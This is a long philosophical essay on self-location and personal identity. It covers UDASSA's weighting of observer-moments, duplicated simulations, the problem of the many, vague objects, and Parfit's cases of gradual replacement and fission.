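The theorem puts no limit on c. Suppose we pick one agent in the Life world, whose state takes 10,080 bits to describe. We can then modify any ordinary language so that the program "1" outputs that agent's state and every other program is a 0 followed by a program in the original language. Describing the chosen agent now takes one bit, and describing nearly anything else takes one bit more than before. The theorem still holds, with c a little over 10,000. But anyone who used this language would be at least 50 per cent confident of being the chosen agent before looking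 at any evidence.

Few people would adopt such a language, but reasonable languages also disagree. The two agents in the symmetrical grid are at columns −40 and 40. If a language needs one more bit to describe −40 than 40, the eastern agent has twice the weight of the western one, so each should be about 67 per cent confident of being in the east. If we keep the language but number the columns from right to left, each should be about 67 per cent confident of being in the west.

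For ordinary predictions, the constant matters less over time because it stays the same size while the evidence grows, so two scientists who start with different languages will come to agree. But the agents in the grid never receive any data that could settle which of them is in the east. Dai made a related point in his 1998 message, saying that probabilities for "I will observe X" are not really predictions, because he only has information about what he now experiences and remembers.

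King and Ravid, in *UDASSA*, explain that the theory is universal in a limited sense: the probability it gives an observer can be lower than the probability under any other sampling rule by at most a factor that depends only on how complicated the other rule is. If the rule "all copies are equally likely" takes 300 bits to state, UDASSA gives each copy at least about 2^−300 of the probability that the rule gives it. Such a loose bound is little help to someone who has to bet today. Christiano told his commenters that he had no idea how to choose a notion of complexity and hoped to come across a good argument for one.

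### What does the claw bring back?

Even if everyone agreed on a language, we would still need to know which string is you. The commenter who raised the Library of Babel called this a "Massive Philosophical Problem" and asked Christiano, "what do you take your thoughts to be?" Christiano could say that two pointers lead to the same thoughts when the beings they pick out are thinking the same things, but this assumes we already know what counts as a thought.

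The universal distribution doesn't remove the problem we met with the glider. It gives one exact weight to the Life agent's square of cells and another to a square one cell wider, but the weights don't determine which square is the agent's observer-moment. Dai's original proposal was about the strings "that represent observer-instants", so somebody has to decide which strings those are before the theory can be applied.

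This may not matter much for some questions. If we want to know whether you are the eastern or the western agent, drawing both boundaries one cell further out will hardly change the ratio between their weights. Carlsmith grants that the theory may have an advantage when it is unclear how many observers there are, since it gives observers weights and doesn't require a whole number of them. The choice matters more when it determines what counts as an observer. Christiano's commenter mentioned thermostats, which we can describe as believing that the room is cold and wanting it to be warmer, and split-brain patients, who may be one observer or two.

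Carlsmith also asks why he isn't a quark. If a claw only reads bits from a place in the universe, as our 60-bit pointers do, it will nearly always return something that isn't an observer. To return a person's experiences, it apparently needs the concept of an observer, which may take a great many bits to write in the language of physics. The theory therefore seems to make him more likely to be a quark than an observer. Carlsmith admits that other theories of self-location don't explain why he is an observer either, but they aren't meant to derive everything from the lengths of programs.

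Finney saw that his principle seemed to allow that "you might be a table, or the number 3". He proposed comparing only objects that resemble us in their nature and complexity. Dai answered, as quoted in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), that someone who already knows he is Hal Finney has no use for the probability of being anyone else. The theory would still help to explain why he is Finney and not a bug-eyed alien, just as the make-up of a pack of cards helps to explain the hand you hold. The analogy works for cards because everyone agrees what is in the pack, whereas Finney's restriction leaves it unclear which objects resemble us enough to be included.

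### A computer two atoms thick

Weighing copies is harder when it is unclear how many there are. Christiano considers a person simulated on a flat computer two atoms thick. Each layer carries out the whole computation, so peeling the layers apart gives two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. Does the person on the thick computer count for as much as the people on the two thin ones together?

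If she counts only once on the thick computer, peeling its layers apart creates a second person, and Christiano asks exactly when this happens. The layers may already have been able to run independently before they separated. Two separate machines could also check periodically whether they still match and destroy themselves if they don't. Christiano found no acceptable point at which the second person could appear, so he concluded that the thick computer counts double.

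UDASSA seems to give the same answer. Suppose a pointer to the simulation on the thick computer has an effective length of 50 bits, giving the person a weight of 2^−50. After the split, a pointer needs one more bit to specify which thin computer. Each of the two people then has a weight of 2^−51, so their total weight is still 2^−50.

Destroying one of the layers, however, halves the weight. Dai asked Christiano whether he could accept that. Suppose you learn that you are running on the thick computer, and its owner lets you choose between moving to a thin one and a coin toss that shuts you down if it lands tails. Both options halve your expected weight, so you should be indifferent. Most people would surely choose the thin computer, since they wouldn't notice any difference. Carlsmith also doubts the argument that led Christiano to this position. Christiano rejects a view because on that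 view it is vague when a second person appears, but philosophers have learned to accept vagueness about many things that matter.

Even the odds an observer should assign to a coin flip can depend on the claw. Suppose the thick computer will lose a layer if a coin lands heads and stay the same if it lands tails. If a claw finds the simulation by giving the position of some of its atoms, there are twice as many ways to find it after tails, so the person should expect tails with odds of two to one. But another of Christiano's commenters described a claw that locates the computer at an early time and then follows it as it changes. Losing a layer hardly affects this claw, so the odds are about even. We would have to know which claw is shorter to know which odds are right.

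*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, another forum post, argues from betting that thickness doesn't count. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin and runs you on one thin computer if it lands heads and on two if it lands tails. Each computer can bet $1 at even odds on how the coin landed. If you always bet on tails, you win twice after tails and lose once after heads, so you should bet as if the probability of tails were two-thirds. If the experimenter instead runs you on one double-thick computer after tails, it places only one bet, and the odds go back to even. If thickness did count, and the computer were a thousand times as thick, you would have to be almost certain that the coin had landed tails. The post adds that if you ask a thick computer how many people inside want Chinese food, it will order as much as a thin one. The betting argument shows that splitting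 a thick computer into thin ones changes how many bets the experimenter can make. It would not persuade someone who thinks that a dollar won on a double-thick computer is worth twice as much.

In the comments on his post about the Born rule, Soares said he weakly suspected that running a simulation on thicker wires doesn't make it happen more. He thought it quite possible that extra identical copies add nothing either, though he also felt drawn to the view that more copies obviously means more happening. The commenter he was debating, who expects the right theory to resemble UDASSA, would be shocked if doubling the thickness of the wires doubled the weight. But the commenter thought it odd to say that copies have no effect, because quantum mechanics already gives different outcomes different weights.

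The commenter then conceded that UDASSA doesn't settle the dispute, because any computable compromise between "every copy counts" and "copies don't count" is true on some universal machine. He compared the theory to Newton's theory of gravity, which is wrong but close enough that its successor looks much like it. Soares expected UDASSA to prove a red herring. He said it gave him answers without making him less confused, and he gave its two main ideas (that copies add weight, and that simpler things have more weight) at most a 50% chance of surviving.

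### Starting from the observer

If it is so hard to find the observer in the world, we might start with the observer instead. Müller does this in *Law without law* (2017), and has since called his approach algorithmic idealism. He assumes no external world and begins with an "observer state", which contains everything in an observer's memory, conscious or not, and everything she is now observing. Every finite string of bits is the state of some conceivable observer, and a vast number of these observers are nothing like people or animals. An observer's current state x alone determines the chance P(y | x) that her next state will be y.

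Müller's one postulate is that the chances of an observer's next state follow a version of the universal distribution, so a next state is likely if it has a short description given the present one. These chances are not degrees of belief, since an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall even if it can't believe anything.

Müller then proves that, in the long run, observers will probably find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Roughly, if a short program accounts for an observer's experiences so far, letting it continue adds little to their description, while departing from it takes extra bits. Müller therefore starts with an observer's thoughts and recovers the universe as a regularity in them, whereas Christiano needed a universe before he could describe his thoughts. Müller's approach also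 links successive observer-moments, which UDASSA does not.

A string of bits is exact. It has no borderline cases, and nobody has to find it in a larger world. But Müller has to explain how the string relates to a person. He suggests imagining a scan of someone's brain that captures every detail affecting how it works, and immediately adds that this is "not an exact interpretation". He doesn't say how fine the scan should be or where the brain's boundaries are, and argues that the theory doesn't require him to. He also allows a mostly arbitrary choice in how to encode a state as bits, which he compares to the choice of coordinates in general relativity.

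That defence is good enough for his general results, which apply to observers whatever their strings are. It is less help to a woman who is about to have her brain scanned and simulated and wants to know her chance of waking up in the simulation. Müller's theory is meant to answer this kind of question, and the answer is P(y | x) for her own x. If her state includes the notebook on her desk, x is a different string, and her chance may be different too. The universal distribution can also vary with the choice of machine, so Müller uses a set of distributions, which agree in the long run but may disagree about what she will see next.

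## Which collection of matter is you?

The woman who is about to have her brain scanned could leave out the notebook and describe only what is inside her skin. But her skin has no exact edge, because it always carries flakes that have almost come off and sweat that has almost evaporated. Scanning only the brain would not help much, because blood keeps bringing molecules into it and taking others away. Many of these atoms are neither clearly part of her nor clearly separate from her. We could get an exact collection of atoms by counting some of them in and leaving the rest out, but a slightly different choice would give another collection that is just as good a candidate for being her. Philosophers call this the problem of the many.

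### A thousand and one cats

Peter Unger and Peter Geach each published a version of the problem in 1980. Unger's example was a cloud, which is a swarm of droplets that thins out gradually, though it may look sharply bounded from the ground. *The Mental Problems of the Many* asks us to pick two droplets on opposite sides of the cloud and consider two collections that are the same except that each includes a different one of the two. The collections contain equally many droplets and may have the same mass and volume, so neither is the better cloud. There are many such pairs, and we can combine their droplets in many ways, so there are millions of equally good candidates for the one cloud we saw.

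This differs from the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which we remove one grain at a time and cannot say when the heap has gone. Each removal leaves a slightly worse example of a heap. Unger's candidates are all equally good, so a stricter standard for clouds would not leave just one.

Geach's example was Tibbles, a cat with 1,000 hairs, alone on a mat. Let c be the whole of Tibbles, c₁ all of her except the first hair, c₂ all of her except the second, and so on. Geach argued that c₁ is a cat, because it would clearly be one if we plucked out the first hair, and plucking out a hair can't create a cat. The same argument applies to the others, so there are 1,001 cats on the mat.

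David Lewis, who imagined the two all-knowing gods, found a gap in this argument. In *Many, but almost one*, Lewis (1999) explains that plucking out the hair turns c₁ from part of a cat into a whole cat, but that cat is Tibbles, so no new cat appears. He repairs the puzzle by supposing that Tibbles is shedding. Her hairs loosen gradually, and at some point all 1,000 are borderline parts of her. Any selection of them gives a candidate, so there are 2^1000.

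The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* presents the puzzle as a list of claims that all seem true but can't all be. Here is a shorter list, applied to you:

- There is exactly one person in your chair.
- Each candidate collection of atoms makes up an object.
- Different collections make up different objects.
- If one of these objects is a person, they all are.
- Any person in your chair is one of these objects.

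Most answers to the problem reject one of these claims, and they differ in whether they imply that an exact description of the world includes an exact description of you.

### How many gliders?

In the Game of Life, we can count the sets of cells that are candidates for being the glider. Suppose that the five live cells definitely belong to it, and that the four dead cells in its three-by-three box and the 16 cells around the box are borderline. Each of these 20 borderline cells can be in or out, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, candidates. Many are the same size, with 184,756 of them containing exactly 15 cells.

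Specifying one of these sets takes up to 20 bits, one for each borderline cell. Because we already know the state of every cell, these bits only record a decision about the word "glider" and add no information about the grid.

Hardly any of the million sets are serious candidates. One consists of the five live cells and a single dead cell in the far corner, and nobody has a reason to call that the glider. It also doesn't determine which cells to count at the next step, when different cells are live. A serious candidate needs a rule for picking out its cells at every step. The earlier definitions, which give the glider five, nine or Beer's 22 cells at step 0, all have such a rule. We might add a definition that counts the box and the ring around it, which gives 25 cells.

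No simple rule narrows the collections of droplets that could count as a given cloud to just a few. We could require a minimum density of droplets, but countless thresholds would do equally well. A person's loose skin raises the same problem. Whether to count her hair, her gut bacteria or an artificial hip is more like the question about the glider, because there are only a few sensible options and they differ a good deal.

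### One person, but no particular collection

Lewis begins his first answer by claiming that we never decided exactly which collections "cat" applies to, and were sensible not to. The decision often makes no difference. If you say that a famous architect designed Fred's house, you may not have considered whether "house" includes the attached garage. If she designed both, what you said is true either way.

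The philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed a method for such cases, called supervaluation. A precisification is one admissible way of making our vague words exact. A sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose you have only two loose flakes of skin, a and b, which gives four candidates:

| Sentence | Neither flake | Only a | Only b | Both | Result |
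|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one person in your chair. | true | true | true | true | true |
| Flake a is part of you. | false | true | false | true | neither |
| You are the collection with only flake a. | false | true | false | false | neither |
| You are one of these four collections. | true | true | true | true | true |

According to the last two rows, it is true that you are one of the four collections, but we cannot truly say of any particular one that it is you. Lewis admits that this is peculiar and compares it to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse.

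Lewis also discusses an objection that he credits to Saul Kripke. The problem depends on the assumption that all the candidates have an equal claim to be the cat. But on every precisification only one candidate is the cat, so supervaluation makes that assumption false and we can no longer state the problem. Lewis replies that we should suspend the method whenever it makes nonsense of what somebody is trying to say. This seems reasonable, although we then need some judgement about when to apply the method.

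The method also has to make "I" and "person" precise together. Otherwise, "I am a person" would be false on a precisification that matched "I" with one collection and "person" with another. Weatherson reports in *Many Many Problems* (2003) that Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin think the theory cannot yet explain vague beliefs about a particular thing. If you think "I am hungry", for example, it is unclear which collection your thought is about. On Weatherson's own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, each precisification arbitrarily ranks one candidate as more natural than its rivals. All the words that could refer to you then follow that ranking, so they pick out the same candidate.

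If supervaluation is right, "there is an exact description of me" is true, because on every precisification you are some exact collection of atoms, and the world description includes its exact state. But we can't truly say of any particular description that it is the one that describes you. Christiano could therefore be right that his thoughts can be described precisely, even though nobody could settle his commenter's question about where they stop. Similarly, it would be true that your Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for your state, is some exact number of bits, but there may be no number that is definitely the right one.

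### Almost one

Lewis's other answer is that all the candidates are cats, but they overlap so much that we can count them as one. Strictly, "there is one cat on the mat" means that there is a cat on the mat and every cat on the mat is identical to it. Lewis suggests relaxing "identical" to "almost identical". We already count loosely in other cases. If two roads merge for a short stretch, we would tell someone crossing there that he has only one road to cross.

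Geach had proposed something similar. He said c and c₁ are different lumps of feline tissue but the same cat, and he denied that there is any such thing as being simply identical. Many philosophers reject this because c includes a hair that c₁ lacks, and they think a single cat can't both have and lack that hair. Lewis avoids the difficulty by admitting that, strictly speaking, the cats are different.

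But almost-identity doesn't help with Fred's house. The house with its garage and the house without it overlap a great deal but are not almost identical, and yet Fred has only one house. The glider is an even clearer case, because the five-cell candidate contains less than a quarter of the cells in Beer's. Lewis therefore keeps both his answers and lets context decide which to use. *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014) argues against the supervaluation answer.

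We would get one house and one glider if we instead counted only things that don't overlap. People seem to count triangles this way. If you draw both diagonals of a square, most people will say you have made four triangles, although there are eight if you include the large ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we may not always count this way, because we may say there are three ways to get to the office even if they all start along the same driveway.

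If all the candidates are people, the world description includes a vast number of exact descriptions of someone in your chair. They differ so little that any of them would be accurate enough for practical purposes such as fitting clothes or medical treatment. No single one is more correct than the others as the description of you.

### A boundary nobody can find

According to epistemicism, each vague word has a sharp boundary, but we can't know where it lies. On this view, exactly one of the collections in your chair is a person, and the flake of skin either is part of you or isn't. The opening argument of the first section then succeeds completely, because the world description includes one exact description that is definitely of you, though nobody could recognise it.

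Unger argued that if only one candidate is the cloud, some principle must select it, and there doesn't seem to be one. An epistemicist can reply that something does select it, probably the way we use the word, but in a way too complicated for us to discover. Lewis finds this hard to accept. We might be ignorant of some fact about Tibbles, but he says that "we never decided how the answer would depend on secret facts". Lewis's objection assumes that the meaning of "cat" depends on what we decide or on some natural division in the world, which an epistemicist can deny. But the epistemicist still has to explain how careless usage could fix a boundary that is precise to the last atom.

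The philosopher Ned Markosian thinks the boundary of an object depends on the world rather than on our language. On his view, only some collections of atoms make up an object, and which ones do is a basic fact with no further explanation. If so, a list of all the atoms' positions would leave out which collections make up objects, and we would have to add that. Terence Horgan objects that the world would then contain an enormous number of unconnected facts that follow from no general principle. The same objection would apply to adding "and these 22 cells make up an object" to the description of a Life grid.

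### Could the world itself be vague?

Each candidate is an exact collection of atoms, but you may not be a collection of atoms. Some philosophers say that each candidate only constitutes you, as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue. Others say that you are a vague object, which would have no exact boundary even if our language were perfectly precise. On either view, an exact description of every candidate would still not be a description of you.

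Lewis makes the same objection to both views. The candidates on the mat look like a cat, weigh as much as a cat and purr when you stroke them, so he asks why they aren't cats too. If they are, there are now 1,002 cats on the mat. E. J. Lowe, who defends the constitution view, replies that being a cat may depend on a thing's history and surroundings, not only on what it is like at the moment.

In Peter van Inwagen's version of the vague-object view, being part of something is a matter of degree, so a loose hair might be part of Tibbles to degree 0.7. The world description could then be exact about Tibbles by giving a degree for every atom. But this may not reduce the number of candidates. If each of the glider's 20 borderline cells can belong to it to degree 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the number of possible gliders rises from about a million to 11^20, or about 670 billion billion. Van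 Inwagen says the alternatives with slightly different degrees do not exist.

Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, tried to show in a single page that the idea of vagueness in the world is incoherent. He noted that such vagueness would be a feature of any true description of the world, so an exact world description would be impossible or would have to include inexact facts. Evans considered the view that some statements of identity are indeterminate because the things themselves have fuzzy boundaries. If we write ∇ for "it is indeterminate whether" and λx[…] for "the property of being an x such that…", his argument runs as follows:

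1. ∇(a = b). Suppose it is indeterminate whether a is b.
2. λx[∇(x = a)]b. Then b has the property of being indeterminately identical to a.
3. ¬∇(a = a). But it is not indeterminate whether a is a.
4. ¬λx[∇(x = a)]a. So a does not have that property.
5. ¬(a = b). Since b has a property that a lacks, a is not b.

The last step uses Leibniz's Law, the principle that if a and b are the same thing, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Heck gives a version that doesn't mention properties. If b were a, we could replace b with a in line 1 and get ∇(a = a), which is false, so b is not a.

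Line 5 doesn't quite contradict line 1, because "a is not b" might be true without being definitely true. Evans therefore adds that if "definitely" obeys a strong enough logic, we can put it in front of every line. The conclusion then becomes that a is definitely not b, which contradicts line 1. Williams (2006), in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, thinks the argument is a serious enough problem for vague identity without this addition, because every supposed case would turn out to involve two different things.

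The main reply is that line 2 doesn't follow from line 1 if one of the names is vague. Williams explains this with a comparison from the logic of possibility. There might not have been eight planets, so it is a contingent fact that the number of planets is eight. It doesn't follow that some number is only contingently identical to eight, since eight could not have been any other number. The phrase "the number of planets" refers to different numbers in different possible situations. Similarly, suppose it is unsettled which of many collections of rock "Kilimanjaro" refers to, and we name one of them K1. Then it is indeterminate whether Kilimanjaro is K1. But each of the collections definitely is K1 or definitely isn't, so nothing has the property in line 2.

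This reply places all the vagueness in the name, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks the world itself is vague. Lewis says that Evans meant to refute only the view that objects themselves are vague, and that Evans confirmed this. Williams tries to save that view by arguing that what a name refers to can be unsettled because the world itself is unsettled. Roughly, he describes a vague world as having several "actualities", with nothing to settle which one is actual. A complete account of such a world would consist of many exact descriptions, and even the facts about atoms would not determine which was correct.

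Others reject the argument because of its conclusion. *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects* (2021) points out that Mount Everest has no precise boundaries and infers that Evans must have made a mistake somewhere. But Everest's boundaries may be unclear only because our words are imprecise, as with the glider. Evans's argument also doesn't rule out every kind of vague object. Lewis notes that if Tibbles were vague, she could be definitely distinct from every exact candidate, and then there would be no indeterminate identities for the argument to rule out. She would, however, be an additional cat alongside the 1,001 exact candidates.

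### Does "I" refer to anything?

In 1980 Unger thought the problem showed that there are no clouds. He believed that nothing could meet all the demands of our concept of a cloud. The same reasoning applies to people, and around that time he published papers called "I Do Not Exist" and "Why There Are No People". A description of the world would then be complete without describing you, because you wouldn't exist. Unger now writes that he blushes to recall these arguments, and considers it beyond doubt that he exists.

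Ismael and Pollock (2006), in *So You Think You Exist?*, reach a similar idea through an argument that doesn't depend on fuzzy edges. They ask what a robot would need to look after itself in places its designers had never thought of. If its goals were about "the first type 17 robot ever built" and that description didn't fit it, it would be pursuing goals about some other machine, or about nothing. It therefore needs a symbol that, like "I", refers to it without describing it. It uses this symbol to connect what it perceives with what it wants and what it can do.

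Ismael and Pollock imagine a robot spread around a room, with cameras in the corners, a box of electronics on the ceiling and hands on little carts on the floor. At night engineers replace its hands, but the robot remembers its plans and carries on. What does the robot's "I" refer to? It can't be the hands, because the robot outlasts them. If we include the box on the ceiling, should we also include the power station that supplies the electricity? Ismael and Pollock see no clear line between the robot and the equipment that supports it.

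Ismael and Pollock then argue that only two things could determine what "I" refers to: its role in the robot's reasoning and the way the robot's body is placed in the world. If these don't settle what "I" refers to, it refers to nothing. The robot would reason just as well, and it would be rational for it to believe "I exist", but the belief would be false. We built our "I" into the robot, so the same argument seems to apply to us. Ismael and Pollock call the view that there are no selves "nolipsism". They don't accept it, because their own rules of reasoning don't allow them to doubt that they exist, but they admit they don't know what to conclude.

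A supervaluationist would object to the step from "nothing determines which thing 'I' refers to" to "'I' refers to nothing". If the candidates are the box, the box with the hands, and the box with the hands and cameras, "I exist" is true whichever one "I" refers to. Ismael and Pollock say something like this about the pointer on a satellite navigation device. It might stand for the device, its location or the pointer itself, and we are free to choose or to leave the question open.

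Ismael and Pollock have another argument that "I" can't refer to a body or any part of one. Imagine a creature with eyes on long stalks, whose visual field is centred on a point a metre in front of its head. It would believe it was at that point, where there may be only air. It couldn't give up this belief without giving up its beliefs about where everything else is, so they conclude that we can't call the creature mistaken. But they also say that their robot can't rationally give up the belief "I exist", and that this belief may still be false. If a belief can be false even when it can't be given up, the creature may be wrong about where it is, and "I" may refer to its body after all.

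### How many minds are in your chair?

If there are many candidates for your body, there are also many candidates for your brain, which Unger finds much more troubling. Suppose you eat a piece of chocolate. We could say that one body is digesting it or that billions of overlapping bodies are, and the choice seems to be only about words. But Unger finds it incredible that billions of people are tasting it, each believing that nobody else is having exactly that experience.

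Supervaluation is less satisfactory for people than for cats. We can decide which collection to call a person, but it seems strange that a decision about words could determine which collections have experiences. Take a borderline molecule at the edge of your brain. Without it, the rest of your brain would surely be enough for you to taste the chocolate. One loose molecule beside that collection doesn't seem able to stop it from tasting the chocolate. So the collection without the molecule apparently tastes the chocolate now, and so do all the other candidates.

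The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the same argument applied to clouds and rejects it, because whether something is a cloud can depend on its surroundings. If more droplets gather around a cloud, the original collection of droplets becomes part of a larger cloud without changing internally. We could say the same about experience, perhaps because the causal structure of the brain marks off one collection of matter from the rest. But then we would have to accept that adding something outside a collection of matter can take away its experience without changing anything inside it.

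Unger suggests that dualism could solve the problem. If you are a single non-physical self that interacts equally with all the candidate brains, there is only one of you, even though you have billions of brains. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* adds other possible subjects. If conscious beings are physical, perhaps your head is conscious, or all of you except your left little finger, or the collection of particles that currently makes up your body. Dualism allows there to be just one subject in your chair, but the dualist still has to explain why all those brains share one self instead of each having its own.

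Another reply is to accept the extra subjects. The philosopher Hud Hudson drew out some consequences of saying that there are millions of people where we see one. When one of them raises an arm, all the others must too, so it seems that at most one of them can be acting freely. A father could also never tell just one of his sons that he loves him. The first worry seems weaker given that these people share nearly all of the same brain. The same events in that brain produce all their decisions, so none of them is forcing the others. *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024) examines metaphysical, phenomenological and moral arguments that it is worse to multiply minds than to multiply physical objects, and concludes that they all fail.

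How we count these subjects can matter when you are working out which observer you are. Suppose you are one of two women in distant parts of the universe who have the same thoughts and memories, but one has ten more borderline atoms in her brain. That gives her 2^10, or 1,024, times as many candidate brains. If each candidate is a separate observer, and you assign equal probability to being each observer in your subjective state, as Azhar, Guth and Namjoo recommend, the odds are 1,024 to one that you are the woman with the extra borderline atoms. If you count each woman's almost identical candidates as one observer, the odds are even.

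## Can it be unsettled whether a future person is you?

The atoms in a brain are replaced all the time, and we don't think this kills the person, though a faster or more thorough replacement might. A complete description of the world would trace every atom from one year to the next, so we might expect it to settle whether someone alive next year is you.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a series of operations that casts doubt on the view that a future person must either be you or not be you. In the first, surgeons replace a few of your cells, and you lose a few memories. In each later operation they replace slightly more, and the person who wakes up is slightly less like you and slightly more like the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. In the last, they destroy your body and build a copy of Garbo from new matter.

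Parfit called this the combined spectrum because it changes both your body and your mind. If the surgeons altered only your memories and character, someone who thinks we are our bodies could say that you survive every operation. Someone who thinks memory and character are what matter could say the same if the surgeons only replaced your cells with exact duplicates. Neither could say this about the combined spectrum, because the woman at the far end has a different body and mind.

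You clearly survive the first operation and clearly don't survive the last. So either one operation is the first you don't survive, although it replaces only a few more cells than the one before, or there are operations in the middle that you neither clearly survive nor clearly fail to survive. Parfit found the first option very hard to believe. He said that in the middle cases "will that be me?" is an empty question, because once you know exactly which cells and memories will remain, there is nothing more to find out. He compared it to a case where a club stops meeting and, years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. Someone might know everything that happened and still have no answer to whether it is the same club or a new one just like it, because there is no further fact to learn.

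We can describe the middle cases with precisifications. Suppose that operation 1 replaces 1 per cent of you, operation 2 replaces 2 per cent, and so on, and that we could reasonably draw the line at any of the 50 whole numbers from 30 to 79. A line at 30 means that you survive the replacement of up to 30 per cent. You survive operation 20 on all 50 lines and operation 90 on none. You survive operation 60 only on the 20 lines from 60 to 79, which are 40 per cent of the total.

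### Can you expect a pain that may not be yours?

In a 1970 paper, years before Parfit's book, Bernard Williams argued that we wouldn't know how to respond to the news that our survival is unsettled. He imagined someone telling you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that your memories will be erased first, which gives you little comfort. He then added that you will also get a new character, then false memories, then memories copied from another living person, and finally that this person will get yours. It doesn't seem reasonable to stop being afraid at any stage. But if we heard the last version as a story about two other people, most of us would say that they had swapped bodies. We would say that the first person had left with their memories and that someone else would suffer the pain. We confidently reach opposite verdicts about the same events, depending on how we tell the story.

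If there is no settled answer, it is hard to say how you should feel about what will happen to the future person. Suppose surgeons will perform operation 60 on you and somebody will then torture whoever wakes up. If you imagine the pain from the inside, you are already treating it as yours. If you imagine a stranger in pain, you may feel pity, but not fear. Bernard Williams could find no third attitude. Your position would differ from that of someone who may or may not be tortured, because that person has a definite event to fear and can hope it won't happen. Mild fear would not be right either, because the pain will be severe for whoever feels it.

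This is a strong argument about our emotions but a weaker one about the facts. We may have no emotion that suits an unsettled future, since nobody has ever faced operation 60. Supervaluation also explains why we feel so sure there must be an answer. "Either the pain will be mine or it won't" is true wherever we draw the line, even though neither half is true for every way of drawing it.

Some philosophers think there is always an answer. A dualist can say that your soul either stays with the body through operation 60 or doesn't, and an epistemicist can say that "you" has a sharp but hidden boundary somewhere along the spectrum. Your fear would then be the ordinary fear of someone who doesn't know what will happen. But the dualist needs a soul that departs when surgeons replace one more per cent of the cells, and a description of the world that listed only atoms would omit that soul. The epistemicist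 needs nothing beyond the atoms, but has to accept that a trivial physical difference separates living from dying.

Parfit advised us to stop asking whether the future person will be you, and to care instead about psychological connectedness. This consists of the links of memory, intention and character between a person at one time and a person at another. Because these links come in degrees, our concern for a future person can also come in degrees.

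### Two people where there was one

Operation 60 leaves too little of you, but Parfit's other famous case, fission, leaves two people who could each be you. Surgeons divide your brain and put each half into a new body, and both of the people who wake up have your memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, we would say that you had survived with it. But you can't be identical to both people, because they are not identical to each other, and nothing about the operation favours one of them. Parfit concluded that you are neither. He didn't think you should dread this as you would dread death, though, because your relation to each of them has everything it would have had if the other had never woken up. He argued that if this relation is enough for survival when one person wakes up but not when both do, identity can't be what we care about.

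David Lewis replied in 1976 that there were two people all along. He thought of a person as a long series of brief stages, each linked strongly enough to all the others by memory and character. Two people can share stages, just as the merging roads in his example share a stretch. Before the operation, the future Roman and the future Parisian share one body and one brain. Afterwards they no longer share stages, and both have survived.

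On this view, the number of people in your chair today depends on what surgeons do next week. In a world without chance events, like the Game of Life, an exact description of everything up to now could still settle that number, because what happens next follows from it. But if the world has chance events, even an exact description might not settle how many people are in your chair.

Lewis's view has even stranger results for very long lives. *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (J. Robert G. Williams, 2014) discusses Lewis's example of Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. Suppose he can remember no more than 150 years back and plan no more than 150 years ahead. Then at 500 he is linked to himself at 400, and at 400 he was linked to himself at 300, but at 500 he is not linked to himself at 300. Since Lewis requires all the stages of a person to be linked to one another, Methuselah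 at 500 belongs to a great many overlapping people, none of whom lives for 969 years.

Robert Williams also asks whom you mean by "I" before your brain is divided. Two people are already thinking your "I" thoughts, with equal claims to be the person those thoughts are about. He takes it to be unsettled which of them "I" refers to. If one will live in Rome and the other in a different city, "I will live in Rome" is true on one way of making "I" precise and false on the other, while "I will live in exactly one of the two cities" is true on both. Evans's argument against vague identity doesn't apply here, because only the word "I" is vague.

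### Copying the copy

Before an operation like this, you would probably want to know your chances of ending up in Rome. Half seems the obvious answer. Wei Dai put a case to Christiano in which no answer is obvious. A machine copies you at, say, noon, and copies the copy at one o'clock. By two o'clock there are three people: the original, the first copy and the second copy. In the morning, what chance should you give to being the original at two?

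One way to work it out is to halve the chance at each split. You have a chance of 1/2 of being the original after noon, and the second copying doesn't involve the original at all, so

P(original) = 1/2
P(first copy) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
P(second copy) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Alternatively, we could look only at the three people who exist at two o'clock. All of them remember your morning equally well, and if we weight them equally, the chance of being the original is 1/3.

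Anyone who prefers 1/3 has to explain what happens at one o'clock. If your chance of being the original was 1/2 at half past twelve, and nothing happens to the original after that, your chance should still be 1/2 at two. To get 1/3, we must say either that the chance was already 1/3 at noon, because of something the machine would do an hour later, or that chances like these don't carry over from one time to the next. By the same reasoning, if the machine went on copying the copies until there were 999, your chance of being the original would fall to one in a thousand, although nobody had touched the original since noon.

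Halving has a different weakness, which is that an arbitrarily short delay can change its answer. If the machine makes both copies at the same moment, there is a single three-way split, and halvers and equal weighters agree on 1/3. If it makes the second copy after the first, a halver must say 1/2, whether the delay is an hour or a millionth of a second. Any real machine would take time to make a copy, so it could be unsettled whether it had split you once or twice, and therefore whether your chance was 1/3 or 1/2.

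Lewis's overlapping people don't settle whether the answer is 1/3 or 1/2. Three people share your morning, which suggests 1/3. But the two copies still share all their stages at half past twelve. If we count them as one person at that time, as we did with the roads, there are only two people you could be, which suggests 1/2.

UDASSA, the theory that weights observer-moments by the lengths of the programs that pick them out, seems at first to give an answer. At two o'clock there are three observer-moments, one for each person. If their weights are equal, a moment picked at random in proportion to weight has a 1/3 chance of being the original's. If the programs instead follow each person through time and use one extra bit at every split, the original gets twice the weight of either copy, and the chance is 1/2.

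But neither of these is the chance you asked about in the morning, when you wanted to know what would become of you. UDASSA has no relation of becoming. Your morning observer-moment has its own weight, and nothing in the theory connects it with one of the later three more than with the others. The weights are like censuses from two different years, which show how many people lived in each city but not who moved where. Dai pointed out that a strict believer in UDASSA would say there is no such thing as remaining yourself or becoming the copy, and would decide using the weights alone. Dai also thought that this leaves out something people want, because our brains come with an intuitive grasp of chances over future experiences.

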